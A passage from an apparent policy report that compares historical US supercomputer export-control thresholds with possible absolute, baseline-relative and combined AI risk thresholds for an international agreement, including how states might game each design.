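If the government sets the licensing threshold T below U(t), it tries to control computers that buyers can get anyway. If it sets T at or above M, buyers can get a computer fast enough for the use it wants to prevent without a licence. Once U(t) reaches M, buyers can get such a computer wherever the government sets T.

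The 1995 study put the uncontrollable level at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS and expected it to reach 7,000 by 1997. It found many US national security uses at about 7,000 MTOPS and at or above 10,000. A limit of 7,000 could therefore still protect the uses at or above 10,000, but not most of those around 7,000.

This test requires separate evidence about what officials can control and what they want to protect. In its 1998 review, GAO found both kinds lacking. It concluded that the Stanford study had no empirical evidence or analysis to show that computers below the proposed levels were uncontrollable. The study assumed that control became impossible after two years of open sales, partly because manufacturers lose track of old machines when customers replace them, but it did not calculate what tracking them would cost. It also did not assess what countries of concern could do with fast computers,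 although the government had requested this. Its principal author said the data did not exist.

### Whose supply had raised the baseline

GAO and the Commerce Department also disagreed about which supply to count. GAO applied the legal definition of foreign availability and concluded in 1998 that countries such as Russia and China could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated the market abroad and had to obey US rules. Japan and Germany had similar controls, and US officials believed Russia had never built a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS.

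The Commerce Department replied that foreign availability was an outdated Cold War concept and that worldwide availability, which included American computers, mattered more in a global market. The uncontrolled level was around 2,000 MTOPS based on foreign availability, but 4,000 to 5,000 and rising based on worldwide availability. Much of the increase came from products that the United States had allowed its own companies to sell.

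Commerce had a reasonable argument for counting American computers already abroad, since a resold American machine is as useful to a weapons laboratory as a Japanese one. But with this baseline, each relaxation helped justify the next. After the government raised the limit, American companies could sell faster machines freely, and those machines then counted as available worldwide. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) records that the President's report on a later increase in the limit again implied more foreign supply than the evidence supported.

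An AI regulator that counted its own country's open-weight models would face the same difficulty. It has to count gpt-oss when estimating what an attacker can do today, but it can refuse to let developers under its authority cite each other's planned releases.

### A baseline based on a forecast

The increase to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002 relied on machines that mostly did not exist yet. The President's report to Congress predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available early that year. For GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), auditors contacted the ten companies named in the President's report. Only one, Unisys, was making such a server. Others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to make one.

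The prediction came from companies, which had told officials that such servers would be sold in large numbers and that foreign competitors would win the sales if the limit stayed at 85,000. The Commerce Department did not study foreign availability. It first explained that industry had made its case informally, and later said that it lacked the resources. Japan, the other leading exporter, sold no computers of this class to China, Russia or India in 2001. AI companies have a similar incentive to overestimate how quickly competitors will catch up, if a higher baseline lets them release a model sooner.

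The government left a better argument out of its report. The State Department told GAO that controls on fast computers no longer worked because countries could link many ordinary machines into a *cluster*. However, a Defense Department analysis from October 2001 found that a cluster did not match a single high-performance computer, and GAO noted that clusters took more labour to run and were less reliable. Clusters later became the usual way to build supercomputers, so the State Department was right about the direction of the technology. Being right about clusters does not excuse the failed prediction about servers, which was the reason officials gave for acting in January 2002.

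### What the limit was supposed to protect

Concerns about fast computers changed much less than the limit did. In 2001, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency concluded in a report that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help China's nuclear weapons designers. The new limit a year later was 19 times that figure, although the comparison is rough because the limit applied to theoretical performance, which is usually higher than effective performance on a real task.

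Defense officials told GAO that they chose 190,000 MTOPS based on the market and what they thought they could control, not on what a country could do with such a computer. Machines at or below that level met 98% of the Defense Department's own military computing needs, so little military use remained above the new limit. But many of those needs could be met by much slower machines, so the figure does not mean that the increase gave away 98% of the advantage.

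By then, the limit had lost most of its connection to danger, because officials had raised it along with the baseline, U(t), without checking whether any important use, M, was still above it. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) had already criticised the government for not clearly stating which security interests it was protecting at each performance level. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found that the January 2001 increase was not adequately justified either.

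The government may still have been right to abandon the old limits. A limit of 2,000 MTOPS in 2002 would have required licences for huge numbers of ordinary computers, too many for officials to examine carefully. GAO's strongest criticism is that the government removed controls without working out what it would lose. If an AI control stops working, officials could admit it, record the resulting increase in danger, and look for other ways to reduce that danger.

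Government and industry experts also told GAO that MTOPS no longer reflected how well computers performed, and the United States eventually replaced it with weighted teraflops. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the justification accompanying the change still did not fully meet the requirements set by Congress. AI tests similarly stop distinguishing between models when every model scores near the top.

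The United States also raised its limit without its partners. In 2002, the other Wassenaar members still had a limit of 28,000 MTOPS, while American exporters could sell computers with speeds of almost seven times that limit without a licence. State Department officials worried that this would make it harder to agree on other controls. An international limit that follows the baseline therefore needs a common procedure for deciding when the baseline has moved. Without one, each government may raise the limit when it suits its own companies.

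### Where AI models differ from computers

Because exported computers can be counted, GAO could report that the United States approved 4,092 of them for certain sensitive countries between November 1997 and August 1999, and that 141 needed a licence. Each refusal kept one machine from a buyer, even if others got through. But refusing to export a second copy of an AI model achieves nothing once the first is on the internet, because users can copy it without limit. Running a large model still requires specialised hardware, which can also be counted, so controls on that hardware can limit how many copies an attacker runs and how fast.

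BIS can restore a control if it finds that foreign supply has ended, for example because a factory has closed or a foreign government has started requiring licences. But a regulator that wrongly permits an open-weight release has no comparable chance to correct the decision.

Closed models can be easier to supervise than exported computers. US inspectors could check that a computer was still in the right building, but they could not easily tell what it was calculating. China also allowed them few visits, and more than 700 checks there were outstanding in early 2002. The developer of a closed model can monitor requests as they arrive and cut off a user. An export-style rule that treated open and closed models alike would not reflect this advantage.

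Upgrades are a problem for controls on both computers and AI models. A buyer could import a computer just below the limit and add processors later, sometimes without the manufacturer knowing. GAO recommended that the government consider judging each computer by the highest performance it could reach after upgrades. OpenAI did something similar before releasing gpt-oss, when it retrained a copy of the model to be as dangerous as possible. But a computer has a fixed number of processor slots, while nobody knows in advance how much an AI model could gain from better training methods or tools.

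The Goodman and Wolcott condition can be adapted to AI by letting U(t) be attackers' chance of success with the best open-weight model, and M the chance at which help becomes unacceptable. In the invented example with Models A and B, U(t) was 1.2% in January and the regulator's absolute threshold, M, was 2.5%. A limit between those figures could still keep more dangerous help out of reach. By December U(t) had risen to 2.6%, so no restriction on new models could keep attackers below 2.5%. The regulator might still prevent a rise to 10%, but it would need to choose the next limit by asking what damage a 10% chance would do, instead of adding a margin to the latest U(t) after each release.

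Timing is harder for AI than it was for computers. A foreign availability decision can take four months, about as long as the shorter estimates of the release lag. A regulator on that timetable might finish studying one open-weight model just as a better one came out. A President can gain 18 months by overriding a finding, which is longer than most estimates of the lag, but negotiators could still use that time to persuade the supplier's government to restrict the next model.

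## Absolute, marginal and combined thresholds in an international agreement

Governments could write a common limit on weapons uplift in four main ways: as an absolute threshold, a margin over a fixed baseline, a margin over a moving baseline, or a combination. In the combined design, a developer takes on duties once its model crosses an absolute threshold, and the model's added uplift determines which safeguards the developer must apply.

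### A closed model in January, an equal open-weight model in June

Suppose attackers succeed in 1.0% of their attempts with the tools of 2021, and in 1.4% with the best open-weight model available in January. That month, a company in country A asks to release a closed model. Attackers would succeed in 4.0% of attempts if the model had no safeguards, but in only 1.5% with the public version, which has them. In June, a company in country B finishes an equally capable open-weight model. Users can remove its refusals, so attackers would succeed in 4.0% of attempts.

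The absolute limit is 2.5%. The margin is 1.5 points over the fixed baseline or 0.5 points over the moving one. The combined design applies a 2.5% trigger to the model without safeguards.

| Design | Closed model in January | Open-weight model before its June release | Closed model if that release goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute threshold | Passes at 1.5% | Fails at 4.0% | Must keep its safeguards |
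| Fixed baseline | Passes, 0.5 points above | Fails, 3.0 points above | Must keep its safeguards |
| Moving baseline | Passes, 0.1 points above | Fails, 2.6 points above | May drop all its safeguards |
| Combined | Passes if it keeps its safeguards | Fails, because its safeguards would not last | Keeps the safeguards that still prevent harm |

All four designs prohibit releasing the open-weight model in June. Their results differ only if country B releases it anyway, perhaps because B never joined the agreement or because its testers underestimated the model. The moving baseline then rises to 4.0%, and other developers are allowed to release open-weight models of up to 4.5%.

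The example also shows why inspectors must consider how a developer releases a model. If they looked only at what the two models can do without safeguards, they would have to reject both or clear both. For this reason, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese developer Z.ai helped write, recommends lower capability thresholds for open-weight models.

The designs also differ in what they demand of inspectors and in how a country could cheat.

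| Design | What inspectors need | When they must test again | How a country could game it | Once open-weight models exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute threshold | An agreed test, and the model with and without safeguards | When the model, its tools or its safeguards change | Test with little effort, or train the model on the test | Compliant developers remain bound, but attackers are already past the limit |
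| Fixed baseline | The same, plus a control group without modern AI | Also when defences or non-AI tools change | Choose volunteers who make the difference look small | As for an absolute threshold |
| Moving baseline | A reference set, and equal elicitation of every model in it | Also after every important release elsewhere | Publish a strong open-weight model, or test rivals harder than its own model | The limit rises |
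| Combined | An absolute test, then a comparison with the reference set | The trigger as for an absolute threshold, the safeguards after important releases | Claim that costly safeguards no longer help | Duties continue, but some safeguards lapse |

### An absolute limit for cyberattacks

In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues proposed a common minimum threshold with a shared way of measuring it. Outsiders could check every company against the same test, and any company could still set itself a stricter limit. The proposal starts from the extra harm a model would cause in a year, adjusted by a factor for who can use it. Their estimates for a model as capable as Mythos Preview are below.

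| Who can use the model | Exposure factor | Extra harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through the developer's service | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, through a service with stronger filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | About 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

They compare these totals with $1 billion, the level of damage at which California's SB 53 counts a single incident as catastrophic. The comparison is loose because the totals cover a year of mostly small crimes. To get below $1 billion, a company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what an ordinary public service gives them. Restricting the model to vetted customers might achieve this, but Anterola and colleagues say only an audit of the company's identity checks, monitoring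 and security could show whether it does.

Most of the inputs are guesses, as the paper acknowledges. It divides an estimated $500 billion in yearly cybercrime damage among ten kinds of attack. It calls this a baseline without AI, although the estimate dates from early 2026 and presumably includes some crimes committed with AI. It then assumes how much each kind of attack would grow. For phishing, it starts from 80 million attempts a year and assumes that the model adds 20% more, that 12% of the new attempts succeed, and that each success costs $10,000. The result, $19.2 billion, is the largest single item. The calculation leaves out any benefit to people who were already phishing. If their success rate also rose from 10% to 12%, the item would be $35.2 billion.

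A bigger problem for a weapons agreement is that the total depends little on the most dangerous capability. Phishing, scams and other common crime account for $49.9 billion of the $67.9 billion, and a model that never completed the simulated 32-step network attack would still score that much. So a limit of $1 billion would probably rule out public access to almost any capable model. The paper also leaves out defensive uses of AI. Even if these cancelled out all the additional common crime, about $18 billion would remain, though that figure depends on the same kind of guesswork.

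The paper's actual trigger is a single completion of that attack within 100 million tokens. This trigger doesn't depend on the dollar figures and is more convincing. No model had completed the attack before 2026, so a first success shows that attackers can delegate more to a machine than they could before.

Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, to try to keep one lucky attempt from deciding the result. But with the type of interval they use, a single success in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.3%, so the rule only requires one success. Fixing the number of attempts matters more, because a country that wanted its model to stay below the threshold would choose a short test. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would fail all of ten attempts about 35% of the time, but all of thirty only about 4% of the time.

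The underlying figures also appear inconsistent. Anterola and colleagues write that AISI first reported that Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and that a later evaluation found six. Their table lists the six completions beside an average of 22 steps. If six attempts reached all 32 steps, the other four averaged only seven steps, although the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. With three completions, the other seven attempts would have averaged about 18, so the table probably combines the average from the earlier evaluation with the count from the later one. Mythos Preview crosses the proposed threshold either way. But nobody outside AISI had replicated the results when the paper appeared, and governments that do not trust one another would probably insist on running the test themselves.

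### Limits on training compute

Some draft agreements limit the computation a developer uses to train a model, which is an absolute threshold on an input instead of a capability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a limit. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt development of AI much smarter than people, and preventing misuse is a secondary aim. The draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site. Further training of existing models would have a separate limit of 10²³ operations.

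*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes several other drafts. Bilge would reserve training above 10²³ operations for a joint international laboratory and ban it above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Miotti and Wasil would reserve training above 10²⁴ for a multinational consortium. Cass-Beggs and colleagues use "tolerable" and "unacceptable" levels of risk instead of computation, so their draft would still need a way to measure risk.

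Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities, but they argue that nobody can confidently predict these before training. They instead propose limiting computation, which is easier to check. Inspectors track specialised chips, read the training code and monitor what the chips are doing. They do not need volunteers or a reference set, and a model release in another country does not change whether a training run is legal.

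The disadvantage is that computation is only loosely related to weapons uplift. Two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly if one developer removed dangerous biology from the training data. The relationship also changes over time, as Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a training run at the limit of 10²⁴ operations would match DeepSeek-V3 (about 3 × 10²⁴) within a year and gpt-oss-120b (about 5 × 10²⁴) within eighteen months. To hold capability constant, the parties would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research into better training methods, which is far more intrusive than limiting chips.

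Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, many of them with open weights. The draft accepts that governments cannot stop people from using these models and tries only to prevent large modifications. That would do little about weapons, because an attacker can remove a model's refusals with a small number of training examples, which takes far fewer operations than the limit of 10²³. The draft also allows clusters of up to 16 high-end chips outside monitored sites. Such a cluster can perform 10²² operations in about a week, so it could reach the limit in about ten weeks.

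### When an absolute limit comes too late

After June, the company in country A has to keep paying for safeguards even though attackers can get the same help from country B's model. Its customers may move to that model, and its government may stop enforcing the limit or raise it to just above 4.0%, much as the United States raised its limits on computer exports. The Frontier Model Forum warns that developers may be unable to sustain a static standard without industry-wide or international rules. An agreement would address this problem among its members, but not competition from outside it.

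This has arguably already happened to the cyber threshold. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, crossed it in the same month that Anterola and colleagues proposed it, and its developer can no longer add safeguards to the copies people have downloaded.

Governments can agree on higher thresholds before any model reaches them. Anterola and colleagues suggest further levels for models that find unknown software flaws on their own and models that break into well-defended targets without help. They note that AI systems have already passed the first of these levels, at least in open-source software, where one project reported 203 confirmed cases. If negotiators set each level according to the damage it would allow, a country still has the next limit when one no longer holds, and it does not have to invent a new one under pressure from its own companies.

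A margin of safety would also help, and Raman and colleagues recommend one because estimates of risk are so uncertain. If governments consider a 2.5% chance that attackers succeed intolerable, and their tests can be wrong by half a percentage point, they should set the limit no higher than 2.0%. An open-weight model that got past the tests and gave attackers a 2.2% chance would then break the rule but stay below the level governments consider intolerable.

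### A fixed baseline and the missing evidence on biology

A margin of 1.5 percentage points over the tools of 2021 is equivalent to a ceiling of 2.5%. It keeps some of the practical advantage of relative measures, which are easier to estimate than total risk, but the limit does not loosen when new AI models are released.

The agreement would have to specify the attackers as well as their tools. According to Gupta and colleagues, company frameworks largely call for testing whether a model gives non-experts expert-level instruction and help that makes producing and using a weapon reliable. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises companies for often leaving it unclear whether the attacker is a novice or an expert, which can lead them to underestimate the danger from experts. A country could exploit this ambiguity by testing only people so inexperienced that nobody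 succeeds with or without the model. It could also fill the control group with people who had already learned a lot from chatbots.

Anterola and colleagues outline a limit of this kind for biological weapons, measured against the period before generative AI, but they conclude that nobody can apply it yet because there is too little data. Researchers can check cybercrime estimates against breach reports and test ranges. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is no meaningful attack rate, nobody has observed the success rate for the whole process, and death tolls are hypothetical. Expert judgement can make the estimates more precise, but there is no record of attacks to test them against.

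The available tests don't fill this gap. A search found no test that current models have not mastered, that several companies accept, and that covers the whole path from planning to use. Anthropic's trials come closest to covering the whole path. People who used Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on laboratory protocols as those without it, and people who used Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high, just under the company's preset signal of 2. Anthropic judged the next model, Opus 4.6, to be slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the published figures have no confidence intervals, so the apparent rise and fall may not be real.

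For a future limit, the paper proposes asking a panel of experts to estimate how much a model helps at each stage of an attack, then running many simulations that reflect their uncertainty. The limit would apply if at least a tenth of the simulations showed the model multiplying the overall chance of success by more than a set factor, such as 2. Only gains in obtaining materials, turning them into a weapon and delivering it would count, because models already do very well on tests of planning.

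That restriction is poorly suited to a limit expressed as a ratio. If a model raises the chance of planning an attack successfully from 40% to 80%, it doubles the overall chance of success, just as doubling the chance of delivery would. The paper is right that the increase in percentage points remains tiny while the physical stages are nearly impossible, so the restriction would make more sense with a limit in percentage points. The paper also warns that the physical stages may be easier than they look, because attackers can choose among several routes. Three independent ways of getting a pathogen, each with a 10% chance of success, together give a 27% chance.

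### How one country can loosen a moving limit for everyone

Inspectors who use a moving baseline need access to the models in the reference set. If that set includes closed models, American and Chinese inspectors would each need the other country's best models with their safeguards off. Neither government is likely to agree, since this would reveal dangerous capabilities as well as commercial secrets. The set could instead include only open-weight models, which every country can download and test, but then the release of a single more capable model can raise the limit for everyone.

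Suppose countries A, B and C each have a company with a closed model that would give attackers a 4.0% chance of success without safeguards. Under the moving limit, the companies may not remove those safeguards while the best open-weight model gives attackers a 1.4% chance. If country B publishes its model, all three companies can remove their safeguards at the next test. Country B gives up its exclusive hold on the model, but its companies save the cost of safeguards and its technology spreads around the world. The other governments may also welcome the result, even if they protest in public.

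This strategy is an inference from how the rule works, and no government is known to have used it. A government has more means to shift the baseline than the irresponsible developers that the Frontier Model Forum warns about, since it can pay for the model and protect the developer from lawsuits. It also has a plausible excuse, because countries publish open-weight models for research, commerce and prestige. Inspectors could therefore rarely prove that a country published one to weaken the agreement.

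Country B might not have to break the rule. Five open-weight releases, each half a percentage point better than the last, would raise the baseline from 1.4% to 3.9%, and Country B's 4.0% model would then pass. Such small steps might add up faster between governments than between companies, because each government has an interest in accepting the others' steps as a precedent for its own.

Members could agree not to count any open-weight model that one of them released in breach of the rules. This would remove the reward for country B, but attackers would still have the model, and a company could move to a country outside the agreement and release its models there. A moving limit is therefore safest when most of the countries able to build such models have joined, which is also when an absolute limit is easiest to enforce.

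### An absolute trigger with safeguards that can change

Company frameworks already contain the parts of a combined design. In a typical framework, according to the Frontier Model Forum, a model that crosses a capability threshold gets closer scrutiny, and a deployment threshold then determines whether its safeguards are good enough for release. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes categories of expected harm that specify in advance which safeguards a model needs. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* combines red lines, at which a developer suspends a release, with an assessment of what the model adds beyond existing models. Applying this combination to countries is an inference from these sources.

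In the January case, the closed model crosses the trigger because, without safeguards, it would give attackers a 4.0% chance of success. If there are ten attempts a year and each success kills 1,000 people, the safeguards prevent 250 expected deaths a year by keeping that chance at 1.5%. After June, the open-weight model gives attackers a 4.0% chance. Suppose the two models have different strengths, and someone with unrestricted use of both would succeed 4.3% of the time. The closed model's safeguards then prevent 30 expected deaths a year.

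The regulator can then consider each safeguard separately. Strict protection of the closed model's weights is now much less useful, because a thief could download an equally good model. Filters on questions that the open-weight model answers well also achieve little and can obstruct researchers. Filters on questions that only the closed model answers well prevent most of the 30 deaths, so they should stay. Monitoring may also be worth keeping, because it can reveal that somebody is planning an attack, whichever model they end up using.

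A regulator who looked only at the closed model's lead, which is zero by June, would instead drop every safeguard.

The trigger would also affect how developers release open-weight models. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Z.ai first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3, then offered wider access through a service, and published the weights last. If country B staged a release this way in June, defenders would have some time to prepare, although attackers would eventually get the same 4.0%. Staging is therefore more useful against cyberattacks, where defenders can repair software in the meantime, than against biological weapons.

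The combined design does not fully remove the incentive for strategic release, because country B's publication still lets companies drop some safeguards. An agreement could reduce the incentive by keeping some duties in force whatever is released, such as testing, monitoring and incident reporting. It could also give governments new duties once open-weight models pass the trigger. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says that if a released model turns out to belong in its most dangerous category, the response has to shift to the wider ecosystem. For a government, this could mean paying for urgent software repairs or requiring checks on synthetic DNA orders.

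This is the most demanding of the four designs for inspectors. They have to measure a model's absolute level and estimate how much each safeguard prevents when other models are also available. For cyberattacks, test ranges provide a starting point. For biological weapons, governments might initially have to treat the trigger as crossed whenever a developer cannot rule out that it has been, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

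### Keeping the tests and the reference set up to date

Someone has to preserve a fixed baseline. The problems in earlier trials suggest that a frozen test set should contain the tasks and grading rules, the profile of the volunteers, the control group's tools, the results from the original trial, and limits on the time and computation that testers may spend on each model. Inspectors would have to keep the tasks secret so that developers could not train on them, and replace them once every model scored near the top. If inspectors ran the old and new tasks on the same models for a while, they could express the new scores on the old scale.

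Anterola and colleagues make a similar argument for freezing a baseline in their proposal to limit how fast AI itself improves. They insist on comparing the current pace with a fixed period, such as 2018 to 2024. If the baseline included the latest years, a steady acceleration would keep raising the expected pace and might never count as unusual. A moving baseline for weapons uplift has the same defect.

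Inspectors also need an up-to-date set of reference models, because even under an absolute limit they have to know what attackers can already do. The draft by Scher and colleagues provides for a joint technical body that could maintain this set, although they designed it to supervise training. The body could store a copy of each important open-weight model and record how testers got the best results from it. It could also keep two lists to discourage strategic release, an arrangement inferred from the weakness described above. The first would contain every model that attackers can get, and inspectors would use it to estimate the current danger. The second would contain only models that developers may cite to justify weaker safeguards, and would leave out any that a member released without approval.

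Findings would need expiry dates as well as events that trigger a new test. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists changes to the model itself as triggers. An agreement would have to add new elicitation methods and, for a moving baseline, important releases elsewhere. Open-weight models are only months behind, so a finding against a moving baseline could be out of date before researchers had published a laboratory trial. Inspectors would therefore have to rely on benchmarks for a moving baseline, but they would have time for trials with people under an absolute or fixed limit.

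The parties also need a way to change the limit itself. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body can change a threshold at once if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it. This procedure suits a weapons agreement as long as the head can only tighten the limit this way. A country that wanted to loosen it because of a new open-weight model would then have to persuade the others.

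Even an absolute limit on each model can miss the danger from several models together. For example, three closed models might each give attackers a 2.2% chance of success, which is under a limit of 2.5%, but a 3.1% chance when used in combination. An aggregate limit would apply to everything attackers can use at once. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a related "risk budget" that sets an acceptable contribution for each component of a single AI system. A budget for all the world's models is an extrapolation from that proposal and would be much harder to carry out. Testers would need access to every country's closed models, and someone would have to decide who may use the remaining budget. If approval went to whoever applied first, countries would have a reason to hurry their releases. One open-weight model from outside the agreement could also use up the whole budget.
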